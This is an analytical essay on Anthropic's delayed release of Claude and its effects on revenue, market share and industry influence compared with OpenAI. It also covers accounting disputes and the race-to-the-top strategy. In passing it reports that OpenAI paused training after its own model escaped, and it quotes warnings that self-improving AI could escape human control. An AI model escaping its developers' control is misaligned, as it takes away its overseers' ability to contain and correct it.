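
In the United States the gap is smaller but still wide. Emarketer's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecasts that 5.4% of American internet users will use Claude weekly in 2026, compared with 30% for ChatGPT and 21.8% for Gemini.

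### How much of the gap comes from the delay

ChatGPT had at most about 100 million weekly users when Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, so about nine in ten of its current users chose it, or were still choosing it, when an alternative was available.

An early lead can still matter because people form habits. The venture capital firm a16z found that for most of 2025, fewer than 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users visited another big provider, and only 9% of consumers paid for more than one of four leading AI products. It thought the market might be "winner take most". If people stay with the first assistant they try and tell their friends about it, the lead from a 15-week head start could keep growing for years.

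Google's experience suggests that a company can recover from a late start. Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023, the same month Anthropic launched Claude, and Bard had an embarrassing start. Yet the service, now called Gemini, grew to a billion monthly users. Between August and November 2025, visits to Gemini's website doubled while visits to ChatGPT's rose about 1%, according to Muppidi. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, credited the new Gemini 3 model, and a popular image generator also helped. In December Altman declared an eight-week "code red" at OpenAI, three years after Google had declared its own over ChatGPT.

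A late start didn't prevent Google from building a huge audience, and it can't explain why Gemini has so many more users than Claude. But Google could promote Gemini to people who already used its search engine and phones. Anthropic had no such audience, and neither did OpenAI before ChatGPT. A startup may need to be first because it has no other way of reaching people. Google's success therefore shows that a very large company can wait and still succeed, but not that Anthropic lost nothing by waiting.

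Launching in the summer of 2022 would probably not have brought Anthropic the success that ChatGPT had. Anthropic would have needed a waiting list, and OpenAI might have released a free competitor, open to everyone, within a couple of weeks.

Anthropic's later choices also kept Claude small. Emarketer noted that the company has declined to build image generators, browsers and shopping tools. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no advertising business in Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares. Without advertising, users who don't pay cost the company money and bring in little. Amodei told Big Technology that most of Anthropic's revenue came from other companies building its models into their products. An Emarketer analyst quoted in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* called Claude "just not competitive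 as a consumer AI platform".

Brand also mattered. In September 2023, an interviewer introduced Claude as less familiar to people than ChatGPT or Bard (Fortune, 2023). Bard was no older than Claude, so it must have been better known mostly because of Google's name.

These causes are hard to separate from the delay, because ChatGPT's success helped pay for what came next. If Anthropic had released first, it might have received some of the money that went to OpenAI in early 2023 and used it to buy the chips it lacked. But OpenAI was already raising money before ChatGPT came out, and Microsoft was already its partner.

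The delay probably explains a small part of the consumer gap. Anthropic had three years after ChatGPT's launch to build a product for the general public, but put most of its effort elsewhere.

### How Anthropic passed OpenAI in revenue

AI companies usually report a run rate, which is recent revenue projected over a full year. If a company takes in $5 billion in a month, its run rate is $60 billion.

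| Date | Anthropic's run rate | OpenAI's run rate |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $1 billion | About $6 billion |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | About $21 billion |
| July and August 2026 | $65 billion | Over $40 billion |
| October 2026 | $81 billion | About $50 billion |

The first three rows use *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). It gives combined totals for the two companies at the end of 2024 and 2025, so OpenAI's figures for those dates are the totals minus Anthropic's. Anthropic's latest figure is from *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026).

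Anthropic's run rate rose from $14 billion in February 2026 to $30 billion in April, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. If OpenAI's run rate grew steadily between January and August, it was about $28 billion in mid-April, so Anthropic passed OpenAI around then on reported figures.

Soon afterwards, in late May, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, above OpenAI's for the first time, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported. OpenAI was then valued at $852 billion. Anthropic had raised less money over its lifetime, $127 billion against OpenAI's $186 billion, according to an analyst quoted in DW's *Why Anthropic has the edge over OpenAI in IPO race* (2026).

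Anthropic began trading on the stock market on November 19 at a value of about $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). Its IPO raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The company was briefly worth over $2 trillion that day, and its shares closed up 17% (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Surges In Market Debut After Biggest IPO On Record*, 2026). A week later, Parekh put Anthropic's traded shares at about $1.2 trillion, roughly level with OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation in its last private round.

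Valuations mostly reflect expectations about the future. PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify even the $965 billion figure. Revenue already earned is better evidence of whether and how much the delay hurt Anthropic's market position.

### The dispute over gross and net revenue

OpenAI says Anthropic's accounting method overstates its revenue. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff that the company considered Anthropic's financials inflated, according to a Reuters story carried by Inside Retail.

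The dispute is about how to count sales through partners. Many businesses buy Claude from a cloud provider, such as Amazon or Google. Mills (2026) explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that Anthropic records the full amount these customers pay as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. This is called gross revenue. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, which is called net revenue.

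Both methods follow American accounting rules. The choice depends on who controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the service. Anthropic says it is the "principal" in these sales and that the cloud companies are only distribution channels.

The size of the effect on Anthropic can be estimated from a draft prospectus that Reuters obtained. 龙, in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, gives the main figures:

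1. In 2025 Anthropic had revenue of almost $4.6 billion, of which 47%, or about $2.16 billion, came through Amazon and Google.
2. It paid them about $351 million for distribution, or 16 cents for each dollar of those sales.
3. Subtracting the fees leaves about $4.25 billion, which is 8% less than Anthropic reported.

If the same percentage applied in October 2026, Anthropic's run rate would fall from $81 billion to about $75 billion. Even if every sale had gone through a cloud provider that kept 16 cents of each dollar, the run rate would still be $68 billion, well above OpenAI's $50 billion.

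Converting OpenAI's figure instead narrows Anthropic's lead. In September, several news outlets reported that OpenAI had a run rate of $70 billion. Mills found that this was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method for investors who wanted a direct comparison. Anthropic's lead is about 16% if both companies count gross revenue ($81 billion against $70 billion) and about 50% if both count net ($75 billion against $50 billion). The difference between the two leads suggests that OpenAI's partners keep a bigger share of the sales they handle than Anthropic's do.

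Gross revenue better measures how much customers spend on each company's models, while net revenue better measures how much each company has left to spend. Converting between the two is inexact in either direction. 董's *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”* cites a Bloomberg report that investors tried to put the two companies on the same basis and concluded that they had too little information. According to the same report, OpenAI expects to reach about $70 billion by the end of 2026 under its own method, which is easy to confuse with September's restated figure.

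Measured by gross revenue, Anthropic probably caught up with OpenAI in about May, a month later than the reported figures suggest. This assumes that restating OpenAI's revenue would have raised it by 40% in the spring, as it did in September.

Run rates also overstate what fast-growing companies have earned. Anthropic's was over $9 billion at the end of 2025, twice its revenue for that year. Actual revenue gives a steadier comparison. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports $16.29 billion for the first six months of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter. Together that is about $33 billion in nine months, while OpenAI expected about $35 billion for the whole year. Subtracting 8% from Anthropic's total for cloud fees doesn't change the comparison much.

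Anthropic's lead may not last. Its revenue grew 45% in the third quarter. Mowshowitz considered that slow for the company and blamed it partly on unpopular models and stronger competition from OpenAI.

### What Anthropic gained by coming second

Anthropic caught up mainly by selling to businesses, and above all to programmers. Claude Code, its tool for writing and editing software, launched in mid-2025, reached a run rate of $1 billion within six months, and had passed $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Futurum Group. 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026) reported that about $3.8 billion of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from customers who paid by usage and only $789 million from subscriptions.

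This business has an advantage over a mass-market chatbot because every customer pays. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in June 2026, but most used it for free. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told DW that making money from so many free users was "fundamentally different and more difficult". He also thought that getting there first "doesn't win the battle" and that the outcome would depend on whose models large companies adopted.

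Claude does well on revenue even among phone apps. Charles River Associates found that it earned 61% more than Gemini from far fewer users, or about 40 times as much per user. It also earns more per user than ChatGPT, according to The Next Web's *Claude earns more revenue per user than ChatGPT, Sensor Tower finds*. Some of this is a selection effect, because people who seek out a less famous assistant are more likely to be professionals who will pay for it. Claude's average would fall if hundreds of millions of casual users joined them.

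The dates only weakly support the idea that losing the consumer market pushed Anthropic into a better one. Claude Code came out more than two years after Claude, and Anthropic was already working with business customers before Claude's release. A small firm with few chips also had good reason to prefer selling to businesses, whether or not it had launched first.

A more plausible version of the argument depends less on foresight. If Claude had become as popular as ChatGPT, Anthropic would have had to use much of its computing power on free users, leaving less for research and programmers. Even in June 2026, the company did not have enough computing power to meet demand, according to Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist quoted by DW.

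Anthropic did learn from watching OpenAI, but this had little to do with the delay. Each company has followed the other when the other found something that sold. According to Inside Retail, Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, around late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. After Claude Code became popular in late 2025, OpenAI put more resources into its own coding tool, Codex.

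Waiting may also have helped Anthropic's reputation. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* argues that the company's emphasis on safety helped it win over large businesses. Withholding Claude can have contributed only a little to this, because few corporate buyers would have known about it. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the decision "set the culture of the company", a benefit among staff that would not show up in sales figures.

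### What OpenAI lost by holding back GPT-4

OpenAI lost much less market position by waiting, because it had already released ChatGPT. In the winter of 2022–23, OpenAI was gaining users faster than it could easily serve them. Nobody else was selling anything as good as GPT-4, so a customer who wanted something better than ChatGPT could only go to Bing, which OpenAI's main investor owned.

OpenAI gave up some income by delaying GPT-4, but a chip shortage would have limited how many people could buy it. Losing a few months of limited sales in 2022 and early 2023 can't have mattered much compared with a revenue run rate of about $6 billion less than two years later.

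The main risk of waiting was that another company would become famous for chatbots first. OpenAI no longer faced that risk after releasing ChatGPT, so it could take its time over the stronger model. But Anthropic had no older product to release while it held back Claude.

Waiting the further six months that OpenAI's forecasters considered would have been riskier, because by September 2023 Anthropic had released Claude 2 and Google had a public chatbot. OpenAI might still have kept most of its audience. ChatGPT stayed far ahead with consumers after Claude 3 came out in March 2024, so a moderately better model was evidently not enough to make most people switch. But Gemini's growth in late 2025 suggests that OpenAI could not have relied on people's reluctance to switch for long against a competitor with Google's reach.

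### How large Anthropic's loss was

How much market position Anthropic lost by delaying depends on what it could have launched in 2022. If it couldn't have served the public before the winter, it lost almost nothing by withholding the finished model, although it had lost some time earlier by hesitating to buy chips. If it could have opened a small waiting list in August, it gave up a few weeks of publicity and perhaps an easier search for investors after FTX collapsed. That advantage would probably have faded within a year.

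The loss was very large only if Claude would have taken ChatGPT's place. OpenAI's annual revenue run rate was $13 billion in August 2025, and Inside Retail reports that much of its revenue comes from consumers. If half did, consumers were paying OpenAI about $6.5 billion a year, about eight times what Anthropic earned from subscriptions in 2025. An earlier launch had perhaps a one in ten chance of winning Anthropic that business, given the shortage of chips and the speed of OpenAI's response. This is a guess, but a much higher figure would be hard to defend. That estimate puts the expected loss at around $600 million a year by 2025, or about an eighth of Anthropic's revenue.

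Anthropic trailed OpenAI in total revenue for about three years, from Claude's launch until the spring of 2026, and it is still far behind in users. Most of that gap would probably have existed without the delay. Amodei is right that Anthropic doesn't lead in consumer AI, but his claim that the delay caused this is doubtful.

Anthropic's later success doesn't prove that waiting did little harm to its market position. If Anthropic had won ChatGPT's audience as well as its own business customers, it might now be far ahead of OpenAI, or it might have used its scarce chips on free conversations and never built Claude Code.

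## What waiting did for influence

If Anthropic gave up customers by holding back Claude, it may have gained some influence over how other companies behave. Its restraint could have persuaded rivals and governments that it was serious about safety. Or it could have made Anthropic easier to ignore, because people were listening to OpenAI instead.

### Why a sacrifice can be convincing

Any AI company can say that it cares about safety, so outsiders learn little from hearing it. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023) examines how governments and companies can make their intentions believable. It defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will suffer political, reputational or financial harm if it backs down or fails to keep its promise.

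Outsiders can learn more about a company's motives from its decision to wait when waiting is expensive. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth $100 million to any AI company, and waiting six months costs $300 million in sales. A company that cares only about profit will launch, but one that would also pay $250 million to avoid a race will wait, because waiting is worth $350 million to it. Outsiders who see a company wait can therefore tell that it cares about avoiding a race. If waiting cost only $50 million, both companies would wait, and outsiders couldn't tell them apart.

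This works only if outsiders know roughly what waiting costs, which was hardly the case for chatbots in 2022.

Imbrie and colleagues describe four kinds of costly signal:

| Kind | When the sender pays | Their examples | How it could apply to restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks a public commitment | Policy statements, promises to test models | Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind |
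| Sunk costs | At the start, for good | Registering algorithms, building test facilities | OpenAI's months of expert testing before GPT-4 |
| Installment costs | Over time | Continuing verification, accounting for chips in data centres | Claude's delay |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can win some back | Research into models that are easier to interpret | Free use of Mythos Preview for partners who may later pay |

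They put Claude's delay under installment costs themselves. The other cases in the last column fit their definitions.

A company can undo a promise to pause more easily than a delay. Anthropic withdrew its promise before it had to stop work, so it lost some people's trust but no time, whereas it could not recover the months it had waited to release Claude.

### Claude's delay and the GPT-4 system card

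Imbrie and colleagues thought that by waiting until another company had released a similar product, Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. They believed Anthropic accepted that it might lose revenue to promote better industry norms, and did not expect to recover it through a larger market share.

This reading, from October 2023, was generous. Tom Brown had not yet said that Anthropic lacked the infrastructure for a launch, and nobody had publicly named Anthropic as the company whose chatbot made OpenAI hurry.

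"Decoding Intentions" is more critical of OpenAI's signal, the GPT-4 system card. Researchers liked the card, but it did less to convince a wider audience that OpenAI was committed to safety, because ChatGPT had come out the previous November. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT to be a low-key research preview. Other customers were already using the underlying model, which is presumably why OpenAI saw no need to publish such detailed safety tests for it. But the launch alarmed competitors, and some sped up or bypassed their own safety and ethics reviews. Google created a "green lane" to get products out faster. OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid this kind of race, and the system card could not undo the impression that it had started one.

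*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) distinguishes between signals that companies send on purpose, for example by agreeing to audits, and signals they give off in the course of ordinary business. ChatGPT's launch was of the second kind. People may reasonably put more weight on these signals, since the company isn't sending them to impress anyone.

Claude's delay had a different weakness in that hardly anyone knew about it. OpenAI, the rival whose behaviour mattered most that autumn, had apparently heard only a rumour of Anthropic's chatbot, and so saw a threat. If Altman had known that Anthropic meant to wait, he might have felt able to wait as well, or he might have seen a chance to go first.

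### The report's part in OpenAI's boardroom crisis

Helen Toner, who co-wrote *Decoding Intentions* with two others, sat on OpenAI's board. A few weeks before the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, he met her to complain that the paper seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety efforts while praising Anthropic's. In an email to colleagues, which Futurism quotes from The New York Times, he wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". He was particularly concerned because the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. Toner defended the work as an academic paper. According to The New York Times, Altman then tried to push her off the board.

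The paper probably triggered the crisis but was not its main cause. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the four directors who fired Altman had concluded, after years of misleading explanations, that they could not believe what he told them. By her account, Fortune (2024) reported, matters came to a head after the paper. Gwern Branwen, in a comment reproduced by Willison (2023), called the passage "an inoffensive page in a paper no one read" and thought Altman was using it as a pretext to gain a majority on the board. Altman returned within days, and Toner left the board.

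More people probably learned about Claude's delay from the row than from Anthropic's essay. The row also suggests that OpenAI's leaders minded being compared unfavourably with a rival. But no published account suggests that the comparison made Altman consider waiting longer before a launch.

Toner also said the board learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. OpenAI's directors had a duty to "humanity, not OpenAI investors", but they had no chance to ask beforehand whether the launch might start a race.

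### How the race to the top is supposed to work

Anthropic hopes to influence its rivals mainly through what it calls a race to the top. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and that the public can oversee AI better if companies share detailed analyses of its risks. Good practices also attract staff whom rivals want to hire. Amodei asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few candidates have done this, he wrote, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the press.

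This is plausible, because AI companies compete hard for the same people. But Amodei is the only source for how well it works, and he did not name the practices. Mowshowitz worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will cite whatever the company is known for, which could give rivals a false idea of what matters to recruits. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

Staff can also damage a company's reputation when they leave. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Amodei said in a September 2026 television interview that Coxon's concerns were not primarily about Anthropic. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) reports that Coxon disavowed this almost immediately.

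Amodei admits that being ahead strengthens this influence but also speeds up the whole field. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility* that he had said the strategy works only for a company at the frontier. His November essay is more moderate. He says in a footnote that a company behind the leader can still have this kind of influence, but less of it. Anthropic could therefore give up some of its lead without losing all of its influence.

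### Practices that rivals copied

The best example of copying is the safety framework, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted soon after Anthropic did in 2023, although Anthropic was not in the lead then. Anthropic can't take all the credit, because the British government was also asking companies for such policies before its AI summit that November. But even CA23 (2026), a pseudonymous critic who considers Anthropic's strategy deeply flawed, accepts in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that the company has probably made some of its competitors' safety practices better than they would otherwise have been.

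Promises of access for outside evaluators spread faster. Altman matched Amodei's commitment the same day, and Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since advocated similar steps across the industry. It is too early to know how much the evaluators will be able to see at each company.

Anthropic has followed its rivals too. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4, and Anthropic now publishes long ones for its own models. If Anthropic took the idea from OpenAI, OpenAI gained that influence by launching a model.

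Companies have copied the document more reliably than they have published it on time. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a similar but usually shorter document, and still had not published one a week after calling it "forthcoming". OpenAI had published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after releasing the tool, and critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 too short. Publishing safety results before launch may require a company to delay the launch until they are ready, and these companies did not wait when they were in a hurry.

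AI companies also share some weaknesses. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Anthropic had led with a reassuring headline and given little prominence to some declines in safety. It found comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 and called this a problem across frontier AI companies.

Anthropic may also share less directly with rivals than its theory would suggest. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) checked what companies had done about the safety commitments they made to the US government in 2023. It credited Anthropic with publishing evaluations and advancing safety research, but found no relevant evidence that the company shared information with other companies. The study would not have detected private exchanges.

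### Why companies rarely copy a delay

The clearest cases of others imitating a delay came in 2019, when the GROVER researchers and the student Connor Leahy held back models similar to GPT-2. None of them had a product to sell, so they lost little by waiting.

Among commercial rivals, OpenAI came closest in the summer of 2026, when it gave its GPT-5.6 models only a limited release. But it reportedly did so at the US government's request, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On June 2, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, an executive order had asked companies to voluntarily submit models for 30 days of safety testing before general release. An earlier draft reportedly set the period at 90 days, until companies lobbied against it.

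Anthropic may therefore have influenced OpenAI indirectly, by alarming the government. But officials could have been reacting to Mythos Preview's capabilities rather than to Anthropic's decision to withhold it. They might have been more alarmed if Anthropic had put it on sale.

OpenAI paused training that year because its own model had escaped, not because a rival had held back. There is no public evidence that a commercial developer has ever delayed a model because a competitor did.

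A sacrifice is convincing because most companies don't want to make it, which is also why they don't want to copy it. A rival can match a published policy in a few months while it keeps selling its models. But if Anthropic delays a model, the rival gains customers by not delaying its own.

### Whether a company that waits loses its voice

The usual argument against waiting is that people stop listening to a company that falls behind. An analysis from Fudan University repeats the case against stopping unilaterally, and CA23 acknowledges that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.

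Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) gives some support to this view. In July 2026 Anthropic was politically isolated, but Axios thought it was arguably in the strongest position of any AI company. Anthropic's main concern was also spreading among its rivals' staff, many of whom had signed that month's petition for a slowdown. Anthropic may have persuaded them, or they may have become concerned after seeing what their own models did.

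Events in 2023 suggest that a short wait does little harm to a company's influence. That July, four months after Claude's launch, the White House included Anthropic among the first companies to make voluntary safety commitments, even though OpenAI was far ahead in users. Apparently Anthropic's ability to build models close to the best was enough, and delaying one product for a few months did not take that ability away.

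A company can even attract attention by withholding a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The argument that a company loses influence by waiting is much stronger against stopping for years, because the company would probably lose its researchers and could no longer speak from experience of the newest models.

### Whether leading adds to the race

Other critics think Anthropic already has too much influence on the race. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety joined a group of prominent figures in signing the "MisAnthropic Statement". *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) quotes the statement, which says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first".

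Mowshowitz argues that by racing towards superintelligence, Anthropic encourages its rivals to do the same, while also encouraging them to improve their safety practices. He considers this a poor trade because he thinks even Anthropic's best practices are badly inadequate. CA23 believes Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead for alignment research, but expects that lead to be less than a month.

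Amodei replied to such criticism in October by listing nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. One was to withhold Mythos-class models from the general public between February and June 2026. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote, as quoted by Constantin. He also said that Anthropic's biological safeguards were so strict that rivals sometimes cited them in sales pitches against it. These costs were real, but they were mostly lost sales, because Anthropic's staff could use the unreleased models throughout.

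Amodei's defence also depends on the comparison he chose. He wrote that Anthropic hoped to reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which the company did not exist. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20% without Anthropic, 16% with Anthropic as a close second and 17% with Anthropic in the lead (these numbers are invented). Anthropic would then reduce the risk even while leading, but would reduce it more if it slowed down a little. To justify leading, Anthropic has to show that the benefit of its extra influence over rivals outweighs the harm of the extra speed. The copying of its framework in 2023 isn't evidence of this, because the company wasn't leading then.

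So8res accepts that it may be hard to know what is right when others are racing anyway. But he argues that anyone who decides to build superintelligence because they can do it more safely takes on a duty to do everything possible to change those circumstances. Amodei's proposals for legislation are an attempt at this, though they may not be everything he could do.

### Whether restraint is good for business

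Some critics think Anthropic's warnings mostly serve Anthropic. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus pointed out that the company's valuation jumped after it declared the model too dangerous to release, and that it released a version with guardrails two months later. However, Anthropic's revenue was growing extremely fast that spring, which would have raised its valuation anyway.

Lee (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that sceptics also wondered whether Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it could not handle the demand. Anthropic said its only motive was safety. Both explanations could be partly true. If the company had little spare capacity, it gave up fewer sales by waiting, so outsiders should be less impressed by the sacrifice.

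Thompson (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively and even to challenge the US government. This argument does not depend on Anthropic being insincere. People who are sure that the world is safer with them in front will find it easy to believe that whatever keeps them there is good for safety.

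Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, is harsher. She says Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself while paying too little attention to the harm current chatbots cause, for example through ordinary errors.

Restraint can be profitable, which makes it weaker evidence of good intentions. This is less of a problem for the race-to-the-top strategy, because rivals are much more likely to copy a practice that wins customers than one that loses them. The strategy could not work if cautious companies always lost money.

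Outsiders can better judge a company's motives by comparing its public statements with its lobbying. When several AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, wrote that technology companies had a long history of paying lobbyists to oppose what they supported in public. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory audits, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards governments did not yet require.

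Anthropic has faced similar questions. Amodei lists the company's role in SB 53, California's AI safety law, as one of the nine decisions. But he wrote the list in reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who was unhappy with how Anthropic had responded to criticism of its own leaked AI safety bill. Amodei conceded the company could have handled some of Calvin's points better.
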